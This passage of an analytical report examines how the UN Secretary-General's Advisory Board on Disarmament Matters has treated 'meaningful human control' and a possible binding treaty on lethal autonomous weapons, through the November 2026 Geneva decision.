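The members did agree, as a principle, that international law and ethics "must" guide what counts as human control. This rules out a purely military standard, under which control would be adequate as long as the weapon did what its commander wanted. Because ethics is a separate source, a weapon could in theory satisfy every legal rule and still fail the standard. The Board did not say whose ethics it meant, or what should happen if law and ethics conflicted.

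The Board saw a risk of greater "dehumanization" of people caught up in war as autonomy moved operators further from the battlefield. Members also discussed how technologies that reduce human control could undermine civil and political rights. The Board had at least one specialist in human control that year, the law professor Thompson Chengeta, who had published an article on how to define meaningful human control. The report does not attribute any of these passages to him.

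### 2025: "meaningful human control", without a definition

In the United Nations report for 2025, the Board identified fully autonomous weapons as a significant risk to international peace and security. It warned that, "without meaningful human control", they could undermine fundamental principles of international law and erode human responsibility and accountability for the use of force.

That sentence can be read in two ways. If a fully autonomous weapon is by definition one that nobody meaningfully controls, the warning applies to all such weapons. But it could also mean that they are dangerous only when meaningful control is missing, which implies that people could sometimes control them well enough, for instance by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target in advance. A government could therefore quote it to argue either for banning the weapons or for keeping them.

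The rest of the report does not resolve the ambiguity. In one paragraph the Board recalled the Secretary-General's view that international law should ban machines that can take lives "without human control", but in another it said his view was about machines that do so "without human involvement". Involvement is a much weaker standard than control, since the person who switches a weapon on is involved in what it does.

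Under the heading of opportunities, the Board also considered that greater autonomy could allow faster detection of threats, which "could reduce collateral damage through more precise targeting". It immediately added that human control over the use of force was important to ensure compliance with the law. The point about precision is a cautious version of an argument that no Board member is on record as making in 2013 or 2014. The benefit does not depend on full autonomy, because a machine can detect a threat and leave the decision to attack to a person. Faster detection also does not guarantee better aim, because a system can quickly find the wrong target.

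The risks also include speed, since AI surveillance and predictive analysis could shorten the time for decisions and lead to unintended escalation. The Board thought autonomous weapons might make it easier to start a conflict, because a state could fight without exposing its own soldiers, and might weaken civilian oversight of the armed forces. Even perfect control over each shot would not remove these dangers, because a government could still start a war that it would have avoided if its own troops had been at risk.

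The Board was firmest about nuclear weapons. Until their total elimination, it held, human involvement and control in nuclear decision-making "remained essential".

The Board adopted a general guiding principle that "human control, agency and responsibility" must remain central, including in weapons systems and the use of force. In its five recommendations on international law, it asked states to comply with the law, review new weapons and consider whether new rules are needed, but it did not repeat the principle or set a standard of human control.

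### What the Group of Governmental Experts agreed

The Group used more guarded language in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), where it affirmed ten "possible guiding principles". One was that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another called for a responsible chain of human command and control, but none of the ten required a person to control each attack.

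Responsibility differs from control. A court can hold a commander responsible after an attack that the commander had no real chance to prevent, but control has to exist while someone can still change the outcome. A state could therefore follow the principle on responsibility simply by naming an officer to take the blame.

The Group traced human involvement from political direction through research, testing, deployment and training to the use of the weapon, the option to abort, and a review afterwards. Control therefore depends on more than an operator's reaction time. Thorough testing and a narrow mission can make up for some lack of supervision, but they cannot help much if civilians walk into the area after launch. The Group said only that human responsibility "could extend" to intervening during an attack, where possible or feasible and if necessary to comply with humanitarian law.

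In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven principles. It kept the principle on human responsibility and added one on human-machine interaction. Under the new principle, this interaction should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law, and the amount needed depends on the circumstances and the weapon. The principles do not include the phrase "meaningful human control". In a draft text of May 2025, the Group's chair referred to context-appropriate human judgement and control, combining the terms the two sides prefer.

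The Board's 2025 language is closer to the campaign's than the Group's is, because the Board's members do not speak for governments and the Group works by consensus.

### The dispute over the phrase

Supporters of "meaningful human control" argue from law and from dignity. Legally, they argue, a commander must weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and both can change within minutes. A person who does not know where, when or against what a weapon will strike cannot make that judgement. The argument from dignity is the moral objection Brehm raised in 2013 to letting machines decide to kill.

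These arguments require different amounts of human control. A ship's crew could satisfy the legal argument by switching on an automatic missile defence for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea. The argument from dignity hardly applies there, because the targets are missiles. If the targets are people, the dignity argument may require someone to consider each of them, however accurate the weapon is. Supporters who agree on the phrase may therefore disagree about which weapons it allows.

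Critics say that the phrase is too vague to serve as a rule, because states could all accept it and still act differently. The United States prefers the language of a 2012 Defense Department directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It told the Group in 2018 that control and judgement do not always occur together. An operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises little judgement, while a commander who studies a target and then launches a homing missile has exercised judgement, although nobody can steer the missile afterwards. Other critics think that the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and weapons review are enough, and that a new test would only make them less clear.

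The American point about the homing missile is good, because more manual control does not always mean better decisions. The complaint about vagueness is weaker, since "appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful" and leaves each state to judge for itself what is appropriate. Humanitarian law also relies on open terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, but unlike "meaningful human control", those terms have decades of military manuals and court judgments to guide their interpretation. States also lack a shared definition of the weapons, so a UNIDIR study had to set out separately the definitions of Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

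Both sides reject reflexive approval by an operator. They disagree about whether careful judgement at deployment is enough when the weapon later chooses its own targets, and whether a minimum standard of human control should apply to every state.

The Board's wording does not settle either question. Supporters can quote it, and the Board's 2024 remarks on cognitive ability are a good reason not to count a human presence as control. But in 2024 the Board said that the concept needed a definition, and in 2025 it used the concept without defining it. A definition from the Board might also have had little influence. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* considers the idea of asking the Board for its opinion on AI and concludes that the Board's recommendations are "unlikely to carry much weight".

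When the operator in the invented example has 1.5 seconds for each decision, almost nobody would call the control meaningful. At ten alerts a minute, the operator has six seconds for each, and nothing in the Board's reports from 2013, 2024 or 2025 indicates whether that is enough.

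## Whether the Board has supported a binding treaty

The Board did not ask states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in any of the recommendations it published in 2013, 2014, 2019 or 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres has been pressing for a treaty, which could define human control in law, and the Board has twice referred to his position in its reports.

### The Secretary-General's calls

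In his disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future* (UNODA, May 2018), Guterres offered to help states draw up new measures, such as "legally binding arrangements", to keep people in control of the use of force. According to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force*, he also noted that a growing number of states, some with advanced armed forces, had called for a preventive ban. He did not yet call for one himself. When the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on possible guiding principles later that year, his spokesman welcomed them in a United Nations statement and repeated the offer.

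In November 2018 he went further, telling Web Summit, a technology conference in Portugal, that international law should ban machines with "the power and the discretion to take human lives". Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* quotes the speech and says the campaign had been urging him to say this since he took office at the start of 2017.

In a July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, the Secretary-General added that states should conclude a binding instrument by 2026. It should prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. He repeated the appeal as the deadline approached. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross jointly called for urgent rules, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president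 of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked for a legally binding instrument.

### The Board in 2018 and 2019

UNODA lists two topics for the Board's 2018 sessions, the Secretary-General's priorities and developments in science and technology. Autonomous weapons would fit under either, but the titles do not show what the Board advised. The Secretary-General called for a ban after that year's sessions, so the Board cannot have been responding to his call.

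The Board may also have given the Secretary-General advice that it never published. According to UNODA, its chair sends him a private report on each session. Members could have encouraged him to move from making an offer to calling for a ban, though the only documented pressure on him came from the campaign.

The Board next met on 30 January 2019, almost three months after Guterres began calling for a ban. The United Nations report for 2019 does not mention autonomous weapons. Members said his disarmament agenda should be a core area of their future work, but they drew on its chapters about weapons of mass destruction and protecting civilians from conventional arms. Autonomous weapons appear in a later chapter, on future technologies.

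That year, a panel that included Article 36 told the Board that some weapons cause unacceptable harm and that rules were needed to limit or prohibit them. The recommendations that followed addressed existing dangers, such as explosive weapons in towns. The Board also praised groups of governmental experts as a way to establish norms in a polarised world, "whether related to emerging technologies or not". That would cover the Group under the Convention, but the Board did not name it. The Board proposed to discuss the Korean peninsula, outer space and biotechnology in 2020.

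The Board's silence is weak evidence that it disagreed with Guterres, because the 2019 agenda covered other subjects. Still, his call for a ban did not lead the Board to take up the issue.

### 2024: "comprehensive multilateral regulations"

The Board came closest to supporting a treaty in 2024. According to the United Nations report for that year, members noted a "pressing need" for guardrails around lethal autonomous weapons. They held that creating, designing, developing and using these weapons without "comprehensive multilateral regulations" posed a direct threat to human rights and fundamental freedoms. The Board recalled the Secretary-General's view that international law should prohibit machines that can take lives without human involvement.

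The sentence about regulations is the members' own assessment, and a strong one. A patchwork of national policies would be neither comprehensive nor multilateral. Humanitarian law mostly governs how armed forces use weapons, apart from the duty to review new ones, so rules on design and development would add to it. A treaty is the obvious way to get such rules, but states could also agree on detailed common standards without making them binding.

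Elsewhere in the same report the Board was more cautious. It was halfway through its two-year study and left its formal recommendations until 2025. It wanted its proposals to have the potential for "the broadest possible international support", which would be hard to get for a ban while major military powers opposed it. One idea was to sort technologies in a matrix by complexity and risk, to help decide whether to monitor, regulate or prohibit each one. Another was to hold a high-level meeting alongside the General Assembly, to build consensus towards "a long-term global compact" on emerging technologies.

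Unusually, some of the members' presentations are on record. Jina Kim, a dean at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul, proposed a sequence of steps for military AI that did not include a treaty. States would agree on definitions, outline principles of responsible behaviour and make unilateral declarations for transparency, and like-minded countries would then make non-binding commitments. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a former Indian ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, saw a role for the UN in "rule-making". Anton Khlopkov, who directs a security research centre in Moscow, wanted existing forums to adapt and warned against duplicating existing regimes. All three spoke about new technologies in general, and the report does not attribute a view on an autonomous weapons treaty to any member.

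### 2025: seventeen recommendations

In the United Nations report for 2025, the Board again noted a pressing need for guardrails and again recalled the Secretary-General's view, but it did not repeat its warning about the lack of comprehensive multilateral regulations. The guardrails were also now for "fully autonomous" weapons, a narrower category if read strictly. The Board may have decided to soften its language, or may have condensed a long discussion.

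It then made seventeen recommendations, and none of them mentions autonomous weapons. The table below shows those that come nearest to the subject.

| No. | What the Board recommended | Could it lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | States should review new weapons and share their experience of doing so | Not directly; it applies existing law |
| 3 | States should assess whether specific technologies need new rules, and may ask the International Law Commission to do so | Yes, if they find a need |
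| 5 | Where states find gaps, they should develop a response, such as best practices, norms or binding instruments | Yes, as one option among several |
| 7 | States should seek a common way to categorise risks | Indirectly; the categories could inform regulation or prohibition |
| 8 | States should discuss military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament committee | Indirectly |
| 9 | States should develop guiding principles on new technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission | Indirectly at most |
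| 14 | The Secretary-General should consider a summit on military uses of new technologies before 2030 | Indirectly |
| 17 | The Secretary-General should ask the Board to return to the subject | Only through later advice |

The other recommendations, including most of those after the ninth, cover topics such as meetings of scientific advisers, training, a database at UNIDIR, public awareness and the conduct of companies.

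The third and fifth recommendations matter most for a treaty. Under them, states first assess whether there is a gap, and choose a remedy only if they find one. A government that considers humanitarian law sufficient could carry out the assessment in good faith, report no gap, and never consider a treaty. The Board had already said in its discussion that guardrails were urgently needed, but its recommendations left that judgement to states.

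The fifth recommendation also suggests that states could examine how a "framework instrument" might deal with specific technologies. A footnote gives the Convention, with its separate protocols, as an example. This is the recommendations' only reference to the forum that handles autonomous weapons.

The Board did not name the weapons partly because it had concentrated, it said, on areas where the Secretary-General and the UN could add most to existing efforts, and the Group was already working on autonomous weapons. This is only part of the reason, because the Disarmament Commission had already put emerging technologies on its agenda for 2024 to 2026, and the Board still made a recommendation about that work. Members may also have disagreed about a treaty or wanted wording that nobody would reject, but this is a guess, since the report records no dispute.

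### Recalling a position and recommending it

A recommendation is a request for action. In its eighth recommendation, for example, the Board asks states to discuss military AI and specifies where. Recalling a position, by contrast, means recording what someone else has already said.

Board members can accept a sentence recalling the Secretary-General's position if they agree only that he holds it and that it is relevant. A member who thinks a treaty is premature could sign the paragraph recalling Guterres's position and still refuse a sentence such as "states should begin negotiating a treaty next year". The Board wrote no sentence of that kind in either report, and it did not repeat his 2026 deadline. Readers of UN documents still usually take a recalled position as a sign of approval, with some reason, since a committee seldom quotes a view it rejects without adding that it disagrees.

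Guterres already knew his own position, so if the Board influenced anyone by recalling it, it was the General Assembly, which receives the report.

Campaigners can fairly say that the Board saw an urgent need for guardrails and cited the call for a ban with apparent sympathy, but not that it called for a ban itself. Opponents of a treaty cannot claim the Board's support either, because it expressly listed binding instruments among the possible responses.

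### A treaty or existing law

Most supporters of a treaty want the two-part structure that Guterres outlined. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can adequately control or use lawfully, and restrict the rest, for example with limits on targets, area and time. Many supporters would also prohibit weapons that target people. A ship's automatic missile defence would stay legal within such limits, but drones that hunted people across a city on their own would be illegal.

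The main attraction is a common minimum standard. At present each government decides for itself what humanitarian law requires of an autonomous weapon.

Timing is another argument for a treaty. Jina Kim told the Board that states generally resist arms control once a weapon is widely deployed, strategically valuable or uniquely effective. If so, waiting makes a treaty harder to get, and it may already be late. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, links the demand for a treaty to the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. But many of those drones have human operators, so counting them all would overstate how far full autonomy has spread.

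Supporters add that a treaty can influence countries that do not join it by making a weapon disreputable, and they often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That example became somewhat less persuasive in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. Their decision suggests that such bans are least secure when governments feel threatened.

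The case against a treaty starts with the shared view that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The Group reached that conclusion in 2017, according to a United Nations (2018) account of its first meeting. States might therefore do better to focus on applying existing law. Non-binding standards are also easier to revise, which matters when the technology changes quickly. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, another Board member, observed in 2024 that the target for AI regulation kept shifting.

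A treaty would also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software makes it autonomous, and a soldier could install that software overnight. A treaty without the United States and Russia would mostly bind countries that do not make the most advanced weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

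Verification is a real problem, but it is a weaker objection to a rule on conduct than to a limit on the number of weapons. No inspection can show in advance whether soldiers will spare civilians, yet the rule that they must is still useful in training and in court. Getting states to join is the harder problem for the treaty's supporters. Their opponents' position also has a weakness, because the states that have agreed on non-binding principles since 2019 can still interpret them as they like.

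### The Convention or the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also have to decide where to negotiate it. The Group concluded in 2017 that the Convention was the appropriate framework. The best argument for negotiating there is that the Convention's parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a protocol that all parties accepted would include the countries most likely to use the weapons.

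The price is that any of them can block it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, notes that the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for thirty years. (Its 2003 protocol deals with explosives left behind after a war.)

The General Assembly can decide by vote, and all 193 UN members take part. A treaty negotiated there could also cover police use of autonomous weapons, which the Convention does not cover because it is part of the law of armed conflict. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted it by a large majority. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and a majority vote cannot make states join.

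The Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, with 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* both report 163 votes in favour on 29 October 2026.

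Voting for such a resolution does not commit a state to supporting a treaty. About three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots counted far fewer supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures come from different forums and are not directly comparable, but some governments probably support the resolutions without being ready to support a treaty.

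The Board has not chosen between the General Assembly and the Convention as a forum. The human rights concerns it raised in 2024 fit the Assembly better, since the Convention is about war. In 2025 it recommended the Assembly's disarmament committee for talks on military AI, but it made no such recommendation for autonomous weapons.

### The decision of November 2026

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This gave the parties to the Convention a definition to work from at their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The definition does not bind states unless they put it into a treaty, and they had argued for more than a decade over whether and how to write one.

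The proposed timetables also differed. Løvold reports that a group of seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Bot Mutiny identifies the seven leading the push for a treaty as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, released a slower plan with fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Even the faster timetable would have missed Guterres's deadline. Deen reports that Guterres, in a video message to the conference, urged the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

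Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. After a session that lasted until almost five in the morning on 21 November, the conference instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny. The experts have two years to draw up the rules.

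Accounts differ on who was responsible for the failure. Bot Mutiny and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute it to Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes both countries as reluctant, while most states favoured a binding agreement.

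The Group's previous mandate was to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and it now has to draft the instrument itself, so Deen's headline is too harsh in calling the result a dead end. But states can still make the instrument a political declaration, and the consensus rule lets any party that opposes a treaty hold out for a declaration.

The Board's influence on this decision is hard to detect. Governments proposed the mandates, and Guterres had been calling for a ban for more than five years before the Board first cited his view. The outcome resembles the Board's fifth recommendation of 2025, which also left open whether new rules should be binding. This is weak evidence of influence, because bodies that need broad agreement tend to leave the most disputed point open with or without advice.

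By then the Board had moved on to confidence-building measures, which could accompany a treaty or substitute for one. The Board will deliver its recommendations on these measures in June 2027, when the Group will still have more than a year to decide whether its rules should be binding.
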